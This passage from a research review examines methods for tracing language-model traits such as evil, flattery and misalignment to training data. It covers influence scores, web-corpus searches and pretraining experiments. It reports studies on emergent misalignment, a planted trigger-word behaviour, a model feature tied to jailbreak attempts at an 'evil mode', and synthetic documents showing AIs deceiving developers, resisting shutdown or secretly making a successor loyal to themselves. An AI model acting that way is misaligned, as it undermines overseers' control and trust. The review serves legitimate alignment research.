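Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used four fine-tuning datasets that can make a model broadly malevolent: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had a judge model rate its replies for evil or sycophancy.

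In the main experiments, on Qwen and the evil trait, removing each method's top examples substantially reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10–20% sometimes made the model more evil than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, for example, the full dataset produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while a selected subset produced a score about ten times as high.

Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The methods that need less compute did well on opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples are easy to recognise. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. This makes sense because wrong sums don't display malevolence, even if training on thousands of them makes a model more malevolent. An investigator who relies on the vector filter will tend to find text that displays a trait and miss text that produces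 the trait without displaying it.

The vector filter's advantage is speed. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 142 for the projection difference, 1,170 for Concept Influence and 1,161 for ordinary influence functions. It was about 20 times as fast as the last two, and their times exclude preparing the Hessian.

Kowal and colleagues also tried a real dataset, OpenAssistant, made up of conversations that volunteers wrote. Fine-tuning another Qwen model on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. This result is useful to a developer, but it is weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from, because using so much less data might by itself have reduced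 the evil score, and all the evil scores are very low.

### Why the scores can be wrong

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the average error curves upwards in every direction. Large models don't meet this condition, because developers stop training well before the error stops falling, and the error is flat or curves downwards in many directions. Researchers usually add a small constant to the Hessian to make it invertible, but this changes what the score measures. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their scores approximate only the effects of small changes close to the finished weights, and they expect them to miss large reorganisations that happen during training.

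Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence scores performed poorly on most of the tasks they tried. They blame this on errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty over whether fine-tuning had converged. Most fundamentally, they argue that a change in a model's weights need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

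Another family of methods follows the training run step by step, without assuming that it reached a minimum. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates with the real effect of leaving an example out of one training step and repeating the rest of the run. Existing methods assume the simplest training algorithm, in which each step just follows the gradient. But most developers use AdamW, which also carries over momentum from earlier steps and adjusts the step size for each weight.

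Correcting the formula for AdamW raised the rank correlation with the real effects from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at one learning rate (which sets the size of each training step). For a small Llama model, the corrected method reached 0.67 at a low learning rate but only 0.28 at a higher one. Errors also build up over the training steps that follow a document. This matters for traits because a model can start to represent them very early in pretraining, as OLMo-3 did. If the relevant documents came that early, errors would build up over nearly the whole run.

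#### Groups of documents

Adding up the scores of individual documents can misjudge their combined effect. A model with a single weight, θ, is enough to show this. Suppose each document is either flattering (y = 1) or frank (y = 0), and training minimises the average of ½(θ − y)². The best θ is then the share of flattering documents, p. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for a flattering document is p − 1, so the formula predicts that removing one changes θ by −(1 − p)/n. There are pn such documents, and their scores add up to a predicted fall of

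pn × (1 − p)/n = p(1 − p)

Removing all the flattering documents would actually lower θ from p to 0. The prediction is almost right if 1% of the documents are flattering, but if half are, the predicted fall is 0.25 and the true fall is 0.5. This is because each score estimates the effect of removing one document while all the other flattering documents remain. Individual scores are therefore most misleading for habits that run through much of a corpus.

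Training examples interact in further ways in real models. For instance, small sets of insecure code caused much weaker misalignment than larger sets, which suggests that many examples together had an effect that a few could not produce.

#### Methods that disagree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 ways of scoring documents on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, the output of separate text-embedding models, and shared words. Schoenegger and Roth tested how often one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Only methods from the same family consistently predicted each other's rankings more than 75% of the time. Across families, only the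 embedding and shared-word methods did so more than 65% of the time.

Some of the disagreement comes from superficial features. Keyword methods often matched documents because they shared standard instructions. Other methods grouped examples by how the assistant responded, and sometimes placed refusals of unsafe requests next to statements about a model's knowledge cutoff.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose whichever method supports a claim they already want to make. To guard against this, an investigator could name the method before looking at the results, and also report results from a method in another family. Agreement between two gradient methods adds little evidence, because they are likely to share errors.

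#### Weak effects of deletion

If a score measures a document's contribution, deleting the highest-scoring documents should weaken the behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* for abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. One influential training example was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, answered with a refusal because she is fictional. For each of four open models, the researchers selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most encourage abstention and the 2.5% that should most discourage it. They then retrained the model after deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight.

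The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went the wrong way. But when Luo and colleagues kept the same questions and rewrote the answers to either decline or respond, abstention rose or fell as intended. The change was much larger than when they rewrote the answers to randomly chosen questions. The scores had therefore identified examples where a different answer would have changed the model's behaviour. That is useful for changing a model, but it doesn't show that the original answers caused the behaviour, which is what someone tracing a trait needs to know.

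Deletion worked much better for Kowal and colleagues, probably because half of each of their datasets was bad in the same way. Abstention in an ordinary dataset has no such concentrated source. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) cites a similar finding for sycophancy, which was spread so widely through a human preference dataset that researchers couldn't filter it out without losing much of the data.

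Examples can also have unintended effects. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) built a simple formula that predicts a small Llama model's refusals from 75 of its internal features. They then measured how a training step on each of 200 examples would change the formula. Many examples had their largest effect on a feature unrelated to their purpose, and retraining without such examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. However, the formula was only a rough approximation of the model. On harmful prompts, it predicted refusal correctly 67% of the time, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome.

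### Behaviour learned from the model's own outputs

To trace a habit that came from reinforcement learning, an investigator would need a record of the model's rollouts (its scored attempts at tasks). Ordinary influence functions would still miss part of a rollout's effect. If an early flattering answer gets a high score, the model flatters more, so later rollouts contain more flattery that can be rewarded. Removing the first answer would change the data for all later steps as well as the step that used it.

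Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, include both effects in their estimate. Let Δ be the shift in the weights that results from removing one rollout. After each later training step, it becomes

new Δ = A × (Δ before the step) + B × (Δ at the start of the round)

The matrix A propagates the shift through the step itself, and B accounts for the different rollouts the shifted model would have produced at the start of that training round.

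A rollout's short-term effect can be misleading. In a game about landing a spacecraft, some actions that steadied the craft looked harmful within one round of training but helped in the long run. On two simulated walking robots, Liu and colleagues removed groups of training data, retrained, and compared the results with their predictions. The rank correlations were low, at 0.19 and 0.22, though higher than the 0.06 and 0.14 from a simple gradient comparison.

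Leaving out B made almost no difference, and doing so would make the calculation easier. Liu and colleagues also argue theoretically that the effect of changed rollouts stays small when the learning rate falls steadily. But the experiment covered only two rounds, which gave a habit little time to reinforce itself.

Developers can use such scores to improve training. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes a method that filters a language model's rollouts by their approximate influence. But better training doesn't show that the scores identify where a particular behaviour came from. Nautiyal tested directly whether they do.

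Nautiyal planted a behaviour in a small Qwen model. Nautiyal first used a few examples to teach the model to associate the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then gave a bonus during training to some early rollouts that contained "QZXBT". These rollouts were known to be the source of the behaviour because, in a closely matched earlier experiment, removing such rollouts had reduced it by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of others had no effect.

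The gradient methods mostly found the training steps in which the model learned anything, and among those steps they did no better than chance at selecting rollouts that had received the bonus. Across all steps, about 40% of the rollouts they selected had received it, compared with 9% by chance, but ranking steps by the size of their gradients, with no information about the behaviour, did equally well. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a step changes the model only when rollouts for the same prompt receive different scores, and the bonus created such differences.

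Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each rollout, using newly generated ones because the training logs didn't include the text. Fluency was another confounder. The trained model produced "QZXBT" so readily that rollouts containing it were more fluent, and a measure of fluency identified them at least as well as any gradient method. After a correction for fluency, the main method ranked a rollout with the word above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in three identical training runs, so a single run could have suggested either that the method worked or that it did no better than chance. The second run's figure fell from 62% to 53% with a fresh set of rollouts.

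In all three runs, however, the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed in a similar direction to the gradient of the same word in other responses. Averaging over a whole response had hidden this similarity, because the word is only a small part of the text. Scoring individual tokens may therefore work better for behaviours that consist of particular words. It is less clear how this would help with flattery, which can depend on what a reply leaves out.

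## Searching an open corpus in place of the undisclosed one

Influence functions need both a model's weights and its training text, but the developers of many popular models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, publish only the weights. An investigator can instead search an open corpus that probably resembles the undisclosed one. For example, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) looked for the sources of Llama 3 8B's outputs in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, on the assumption that Meta had trained the model on it. To check the results, the researchers trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked passage and measured whether the output became more likely. A relevant passage could pass this check even if Meta had never trained the model on it.

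### How alike are web corpora?

Many corpora start from Common Crawl, which supplied most of OLMo-3's pretraining text, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). But developers keep only part of what they take from it. OLMo-3's developers reduced 38.7 billion documents to 9.8 billion just by removing copies and near-copies.

Corpora drawn from the same source can contain mostly different documents. *Zyda-2* (Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues, 2024) combined four open corpora drawn mainly from Common Crawl, and removing the near-copies between them cut only about 11% of the text.

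Each developer's filters also leave a recognisable mark. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small language model to tell which of three filtered versions of Common Crawl a passage came from. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When choosing between only two of the corpora, the model scored 88%, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63%. Formatting explains part of the difference, since removing it lowered the model's score to 72%.

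Attitudes may vary less than documents do. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled three pretraining corpora chosen because they share no component datasets. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all three, by between 1.8 and 2.6 to one. The researchers also scored each corpus on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare:

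stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

S is the number of documents that support a policy and O is the number that oppose it, so 60 supporting and 20 opposing documents give a stance of 0.5. The three corpora had very similar stances, and these correlated at 0.88 with the stances of the models trained on them.

These results support using a stand-in corpus to study broad attitudes. But they also mean a model's opinions would probably correlate almost as well with a corpus it had never trained on, so a close match between a model and a stand-in is weak evidence about which texts produced those opinions.

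### From misaligned models to web pages

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, an August 2026 study by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, makes the fullest use of a stand-in corpus to trace a trait. The researchers wanted to know what kind of text the features that drive emergent misalignment come from. They fine-tuned four open-weight models, from Llama, Qwen and two generations of Gemma, on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security. After this, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

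The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of each model on good answers in the same field. They used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were more active after the harmful training than after the good training. This comparison cancels out changes that any training on medical text, for example, would cause. Most of the features that became more active had no obvious connection to harm, and many tracked the structure of a conversation. The researchers read descriptions of the top 200 for each field and picked about 30 per model that seemed relevant.

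Vetter and colleagues then steered the models trained on good answers with each of these features, and about a fifth of the features caused misalignment. The strongest was a feature in Gemma 3 27B that activates on attempts to talk an assistant into an "uncensored" or evil mode. Steering with it made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with 35% from training on harmful advice. As a control, they steered three of the models with 50 features picked at random from the same top 200s. These random features made at most 0.2% of answers misaligned on average, compared with 2–5% for the chosen ones.

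To find matching text, they took one million web pages from Dolma 3, OLMo-3's open corpus, and ranked them separately for each of 23 features. A page's score is the feature's average activity over the page's T tokens:

Z(page) = (1/T) × Σ a(token)

If the feature reaches 40 for ten tokens of a 1,000-token page and is zero elsewhere, the page scores 0.4, whereas a page where it stays at 2 throughout scores 2. The ranking therefore favours pages that have the quality from start to finish and could miss a villain's speech in the middle of a long novel.

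Some of the top pages described villains, often on fan sites about fictional characters. Others concerned domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who presented their violence as self-defence. The top pages for sarcasm features contained mockery and cynical criticism on many subjects, often in blogs and opinion posts.

The ranking does not distinguish text that promotes a trait from text that describes it. An account that condemns abuse can rank beside a story that glorifies it, although a model would probably learn different things from them. The results also can't show how common such pages are on the web, because the sample contained equal numbers of pages from each of 24 topics, regardless of each topic's real share.

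### Do the pages produce the trait?

In the first of two checks, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 top-ranked pages for a feature, and the feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. This confirms that the ranking found text related to the features, but the test is fairly easy to pass because the researchers had chosen pages that activated the feature. A model that learned to write similar pages would be likely to use that feature more. They also didn't report how much training on random pages increases the same features' activity.

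The second check was whether training on the pages would make a model misaligned. The researchers chose three features and kept pages that a language model judged well written and found to contain harmful attitudes. For each page, the same model then wrote a question that the page could answer. In one version of the data, GPT-4o-mini only tidied the page, removing menus and adverts but preserving its content and tone. In the other, it used the page as inspiration for a new question and answer. The researchers also made both versions from random pages.

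The table shows the results for the two Gemma models after training on 1,000 examples at the highest learning rate. The first figure in each cell is the share of misaligned answers and the second is the share of incoherent ones.

| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, selected pages | 2.3%, 73% | 4.6%, 32% |
| Human-written, random pages | 3.8%, 66% | 1.7%, 37% |
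| Machine-written, from selected pages | 6.3%, 16% | 10.4%, 10% |
| Machine-written, from random pages | 3.8%, 9% | 4.0%, 9% |

The human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent. With gentler training on fewer pages, both Gemma models stayed coherent, but under 1% of their answers were misaligned. The machine-written examples, which came from GPT-4o-mini, worked much better. Hidden traits generally pass only between models with the same starting point, which GPT-4o-mini and the Gemma models don't share, so the Gemma models probably learned from the content of the examples.

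The examples also worked across models. Those based on pages for Gemma 3's "evil mode" feature caused Gemma 2 to give misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for examples based on one of Gemma 2's own features.

The negative result for human writing is uncertain because incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, so a model that mostly writes nonsense will have a low misalignment rate. Among Gemma 3's coherent answers, the rate is 4.6/68, or 6.7%, after the selected human-written pages and 1.7/63, or 2.7%, after the random ones. The selected pages may have caused misalignment, but these figures don't show that they did, since they are based on about a dozen misaligned answers or fewer from damaged models. OpenAI's earlier study, by Wang and colleagues, did get broad misalignment from human-written data, but only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or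 the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Across both Gemma models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with examples based on the selected pages as with examples based on random pages. But each misalignment rate comes from a single fine-tuned model answering the same eight questions repeatedly, so the statistical test understates the uncertainty, as the researchers acknowledge. Only the selected pages had passed a filter for harmful attitudes, so some of the difference may come from the filter rather than the features. Random pages that had passed the same filter would have made a fairer comparison.

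### What the pages might have contributed

The simplest explanation is that the models learned the trait from pages like these during pretraining. Vetter and colleagues can't confirm this, because they don't know whether any of the pages were in the models' corpora, and a page can activate a feature without having helped to create it. They say their method identifies the kind of content that may have shaped a feature. They note that a direct test would require adding or removing such pages during training, which they couldn't afford.

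The pages might instead share only the trait's vocabulary or themes. Shared vocabulary alone seems unlikely to explain the sarcasm features' responses, because the pages covered very different subjects. But the experiments can't rule out that the pages share only a theme with the text the models learned from.

Post-training is another possible source of these features. All four models had been through it, and developers often include attempts to bypass an assistant's rules in safety training. Gemma 3's strongest feature responds to that kind of text, but a search of web pages can't return private post-training data. A similar feature reported by Wang and colleagues came from the GPT-4o base model, which suggests that pretraining can produce such features but doesn't show that it did so in Gemma.

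Vetter and colleagues suggest that the misaligned persona already exists and that fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant's role. This fits the steering results, since steering with the features worked in models that had seen only good advice. It would also explain why machine-written answers had more effect. A web page pasted in as an assistant's reply would be odd from either a kind or a cruel assistant, so it is weak evidence of which one the model should play. A cruel answer written in an assistant's voice is much stronger evidence for the cruel one. But the experiment doesn't show whether the question-and-answer form or the machine-written style made the difference. Separating the two would require similar answers written by people.

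The study rules out two simpler explanations. Steering worked without harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning did not create the features from nothing. Machine-written examples based on random pages had the same form and style as the others but a smaller effect, so form and style can't account for the whole effect.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) disputes the idea that an existing villain persona takes over, and argues that the assistant persona collapses instead. In its experiment, three models answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic characters, such as a vengeful prison guard. None of the characters gave the same pattern of answers as models fine-tuned on insecure code. But eight characters are a small sample of those a model can play, and questionnaires are an unreliable measure of a model's dispositions.

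### Substituting another model

For commercial assistants, investigators usually lack the weights as well. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested whether they could calculate attribution scores on a substitute model. They assumed the target's training data were known and trained the substitute on the same data.

To evaluate the scores, they retrained the target on 50 random subsets of the data. The predicted effect of a subset is the sum of its documents' scores:

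prediction for S = Σ score(x), over all documents x in S

They then measured the rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' actual outputs. With GPT-2 as the target, scores from GPT-2 itself gave a correlation of 0.169. Scores from a substitute model two-thirds its size gave 0.165, and scores from one with 3% as many weights gave 0.104.

The substitute's design mattered more than its size. For an image classifier, a substitute of the same design with a quarter of the weights scored 0.28, close to the 0.32 for an exact match. A larger network of a somewhat different design scored only 0.10. Training the substitute to imitate the target's outputs made little difference, which suggests that two models can give similar answers even if they would learn differently from the same document.

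In another test, Zhang and colleagues calculated attribution scores for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using a copy that had not been fine-tuned. This copy did slightly better than the fine-tuned model, at 0.182 compared with 0.161. Attribution scores can therefore be informative about documents a model has never seen. This is convenient for choosing training data, but it means that a high score in a search of a stand-in corpus is no evidence that a document was in the model's training corpus.

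Results for traits are more mixed. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an OLMo-3 model on harmful career advice, and about 45% of its answers were then misaligned. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores and retraining lowered the rate to about 40%. Removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%, even though all the examples were harmful.

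Scores from Qwen and Llama models generally worked less well for OLMo-3 than OLMo-3's own scores. On harmful car advice, the rank correlation between scores from most pairs of models was 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 between training runs of the same model. On career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Correlations were not clearly higher within a model family than across families.

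Luo and colleagues changed how often models decline questions by rewriting influential examples. They also tried using one small model's ranking of influential examples for three other models. Rewriting examples from the small model's ranking had more or less effect than rewriting those from each model's own ranking, depending on the model and the stage of training. A substitute model's ranking can therefore suggest documents to test, but it may not hold for the target model.

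Choosing documents by how harmful they look is an unreliable alternative. When Paulo and colleagues removed the career advice that an automatic classifier rated most harmful, the misalignment rate barely changed. Someone who picks out the most harmful-looking pages from a stand-in corpus could similarly miss the ones that matter most.

### Searching for exact wording

Researchers who study a fully open model can search its actual training data instead of a substitute. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's reply and its complete training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply.

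The tool is fast because its developers indexed the training text in advance. The index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match that starts at a given word of the reply, the tool looks up where the reply from that word onward would fall in the list. The longest match is always at one of the two entries next to that place, so the tool checks only those two.

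The tool then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products. For example, three tokens that each make up one in 10,000 of the corpus give one in a trillion, so they count as more unusual than five tokens that each make up one in 50, which give about 3 in a billion. The tool shows up to ten documents for each match. In one example, it traced "I'm going on an adventure", from a story in the style of Tolkien, to fan fiction about hobbits.

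Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output. The model may have learned the phrase from other copies, or put it together from common words. A small change in wording can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code in which the researchers had renamed variables and functions. It worked well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15, the new names broke up the match and the true source no longer ranked first.

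Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, applied the tool to moral judgement, which is closer to a trait. They traced more than 26,000 English answers in which OLMo-2-32B reasoned about whether an action was permissible. Only about 3.1% of the tokens were part of a match, and most of those were in the reasoning, not the final decision. Answers that agreed with human judgements matched the corpus no more than those that didn't. The model was therefore probably not just reciting moral verdicts, but the results don't show which texts shaped its judgement.

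The matches are also easy to misread as evidence of which stage of training the model learned an answer from. Pretraining supplied 96.4% of the documents that matched the English answers, and post-training only 2.8%. But post-training data make up 0.05% of the documents in the index, so they matched about 50 times as often as expected from their share. Farid and colleagues saw a larger share of late-stage matches in some other languages, and suggest that those documents may simply contain explanations written in a similar style.

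Exact matching is most useful for a trait that comes with a distinctive phrase. If a compliment that an assistant often uses is common in the post-training data but almost absent from the pretraining corpus, the assistant probably didn't learn it from the web. An investigator could then read the sample answers that contain the compliment and check whether they flatter the user in other ways.

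## Training models on altered corpora to test a suspected source

A matching phrase or a high influence score suggests that a document contributed to a trait. The most direct test is to train one model on a corpus that includes the suspect documents and another on the same corpus without them. If nothing else differs, the documents caused the difference:

effect = (trait with the documents) − (trait without them)

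Existing models usually differ in many ways at once, but in these experiments the researchers choose the one thing that varies. Chance can still affect the result because training involves random choices, such as the order of the documents. Ideally, researchers would train several models on each corpus and compare the averages.

Removing text from the corpus can show that the text contributed to the trait, but it can also miss a real source. If either of two forums would have been enough to teach a model to flatter, the model will still flatter after one of them is removed. Adding text shows only that such text can produce the trait, which could be true even if the original corpus contained none of it.

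The result is about the model the researchers trained. To apply it to a commercial assistant, an investigator has to assume that the undisclosed corpus contains similar text in similar proportions, that a much larger model would learn from that text in the same way, and that the developer's post-training did not undo the effect.

### Adding and removing text about AI

If assistants take part of their character from what the corpus says about AI, changing that text should change how they behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, a stage called midtraining. The researchers compared four versions of the corpus:

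- The unfiltered corpus was ordinary web text, including whatever it said about AI.
- For the filtered corpus, a keyword filter removed documents about AI. It took out about 9% of the pretraining text, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents.
- The misaligned-AI corpus was the unfiltered one plus about 1% of machine-written documents in which AI systems do things like deceive their developers or resist shutdown.
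- The aligned-AI corpus was the unfiltered one plus about 1% of documents in which AI systems face similar situations and behave well.

To test the models, the researchers used 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 scenarios based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 based on a textbook. Each prompt told the model that it was an AI. The researchers averaged the answers over eight versions of each prompt, with the two actions in both orders.

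The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before and after post-training.

| Corpus | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

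The clearest result is the gap between 51% and 9%. The two sets of added documents were alike in number, format and subject, so the gap must come from how the AI systems in them behave, rather than from a machine-written style or a larger amount of text about AI.

For someone tracing a trait, the fall from 45% to 31% matters more because it shows the effect of text that was already on the web. But the filter removed much more than frightening stories about AI. Many of the documents it caught were technical writing about machine learning, and one was a podcast transcript that mentioned conflict with another intelligent species, so the experiment doesn't show which removed documents caused the fall.

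The unfiltered model, which scored 45%, may have had only a weak preference either way, and so may the model that scored 51%. A model that ignored the content of the scenarios would score 50%, because each action appears equally often in each position. A model that guessed on 80% of the questions and chose the misaligned action on a quarter of the rest would score 45%. The models trained with aligned-AI documents clearly preferred the aligned action.

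### Did the documents teach the test?

For every article question, the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind, all describing an AI in a similar situation. The model trained on the aligned-AI documents had effectively read the answers many times, which is why the researchers generated no documents for the textbook questions. Misaligned choices on these questions still fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had not just memorised particular answers.

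The trained model could still have learned a simple rule, such as choosing whatever leaves the developers in control. A single model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar risks, so such a rule would work on both. The misaligned-AI documents had no effect on the textbook questions, which suggests that the small rise on the article questions came from the specific situations the documents described.

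The good answer is also obvious. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when Tice and colleagues told it to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when they told it to answer as a misaligned AI would. The test therefore measures whether a model expects an AI to choose an obviously good action. It can't show what the model would do in a long task with real tools, which models of this size can't handle.

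Other results suggest that the effect was fairly narrow. On TRAIT, the 8,000-question personality test, the Big Five scores hardly differed between the models. Before post-training, the model trained with aligned-AI documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered one, but post-training removed most such differences. The researchers also fine-tuned all four models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. All of them became broadly misaligned, and no corpus gave consistent protection.

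Fiction worked much less well than documents about the test scenarios. The researchers rewrote 5,219 public-domain stories to include a good AI, such as a steadfast AI companion in *Huckleberry Finn*. They suggest that too much of each story is plot and scenery, or that small models can't generalize from everyday kindness to high-stakes decisions. Anthropic has since had more success with stories in its own models. But the poor result also fits the simpler explanation that the main documents worked because they closely resembled the test.

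### The awkward result after post-training

All four models received the same post-training on about 2.15 million sample conversations and 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model trained with aligned-AI documents still made the fewest misaligned choices. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, that model chose the misaligned action on 9% of article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Further training on programming and multiple-choice questions did not remove these differences.

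The model with misaligned-AI documents, however, went from worst to second best. Its rate on the article questions fell from 51% to 27%, well below the unfiltered model's 41%. The theory seems to predict the opposite. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has read a lot about bad behaviour represents it more clearly, which makes the behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. They cite earlier research that found something similar for toxic text.

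The timing of the documents also seems to matter. In other versions of the experiment, researchers added misaligned-AI documents only during midtraining or only in a final billion tokens of training. Before post-training, these models chose the misaligned action on 67% and 74% of the article questions, far above chance. After post-training, the rates were still about 47%, higher than the unfiltered model's. Similar documents raised the final rate when they were added late and lowered it when they were included throughout training, although the late versions also used only about a tenth as many.

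Chance could explain some of this, because the researchers trained each version only once. Their error bars reflect variation across the eight prompts, not between training runs. The model trained on misaligned-AI documents throughout also became less misaligned early in midtraining, although the share of such documents had not changed, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The evidence that aligned-AI documents help is much stronger. The researchers tried six combinations of filtering and timing, and before post-training all six models chose the misaligned action on less than 10% of the questions.

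Good behavior doesn't prove that an assistant was trained on flattering accounts of AI. A finished OLMo-3 model of about the same size, with no aligned-AI documents added to its corpus, chose the misaligned action on 14% of the article questions, close to the 12% for the model with added aligned-AI documents. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which tended to erase the effect of added documents in a similar OpenAI experiment.

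### Does writing style cause personality?

In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) make the more ambitious claim that features of writing style cause particular personality traits. They continued pretraining separate copies of Llama 3 8B on 11 mixtures of text, such as court opinions, classic literature, or scientific papers with mathematics. Each mixture had about 69 million tokens. They then gave the 11 models a 1,000-item version of the Machine Personality Inventory and measured the style of each mixture, including its sentence length, variety of words and share of commands, such as "Fix the syntax error".

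The researchers conclude that frequent commands in the training text make a model more extraverted, but their figures don't support this. Across the 11 models, the correlation between the share of commands and the extraversion score is about −0.3, which is slightly in the opposite direction and, with so few models, could easily be chance. The mathematical mixture had by far the most commands, yet the model trained on it scored 2.99 for extraversion, below the average of 3.03. The researchers call this result paradoxical and attribute it to the frequent use of "we" in mathematical writing.

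Their explanation of conscientiousness has a similar problem. They argue that long sentences make a model conscientious only if the vocabulary is repetitive, and compare a model trained on philosophy and law, which scored 3.30, with one trained on literature and Wikipedia, which scored 2.93. But a third model, trained on medical papers and Wikipedia, had the highest score, 3.46, even though its training text also had long sentences and used a more varied vocabulary than the philosophy and law texts. With five measures of style and five traits, there are 25 possible relationships, so some will look convincing by chance.

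The differences between models are also small. With about 200 items per trait and answers that typically vary by 1.3 points, each average has a standard error of roughly 1.3/√200, or 0.09. The difference between two models then has a standard error of about 0.13, and the highest and lowest extraversion scores among the 11 are only 0.25 apart. All 11 models scored below the original Llama's 3.33. Further training of this kind may lower the score regardless of the text, and training a model on a random mixture of the same texts would have tested this.

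The experiment changes the training text, so it could in principle show that a mixture as a whole changed the scores. But it can't separate the effect of style from the effects of the other differences between a court opinion and a computer program. To test the claim about commands, researchers could take one collection of text, rewrite some of its statements as commands with the same content, and train several models on each version. They would also need a better measure than a questionnaire, since questionnaire scores often don't predict what a model does.

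### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data of OLMo and T5, which let them test its influence without pretraining new models. OLMo's original instruction data was Tulu-2, and T5's was Flan. Overall, the models' cognitive biases depended more on the base model than on the instruction data, but scores for individual biases were more varied. The table gives two examples, each averaged over three training runs.

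| Model and instruction data | Belief bias | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo with Tulu-2 | −0.20 | 0.19 |
| OLMo with Flan | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| T5 with Tulu-2 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| T5 with Flan | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The effect of the base model is the average for T5 minus the average for OLMo. For belief bias, that is 0.09 − (−0.215), or about 0.31. The effect of the instruction data is the average for Tulu-2 minus the average for Flan, which for belief bias is −0.06 − (−0.065), or almost zero. For loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, changing the base model makes a difference of only about 0.03, while changing the instruction data makes a difference of about 0.24.

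These are two of 32 biases, and searching that many would turn up some neat patterns by chance. Still, all six models trained on Tulu-2 showed some loss aversion, and none of the six trained on Flan scored above 0.01. An investigator interested in one trait should look at the result for that trait, because the average over many traits can point to the wrong stage of training.

The repeated runs also show that a single run can be misleading. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 three times, changing only the random seed. The resulting models scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Anyone who had trained only the third model would have reported the opposite tendency from the other two. Pretraining experiments rarely include such repeats, so small differences between their models deserve little confidence.

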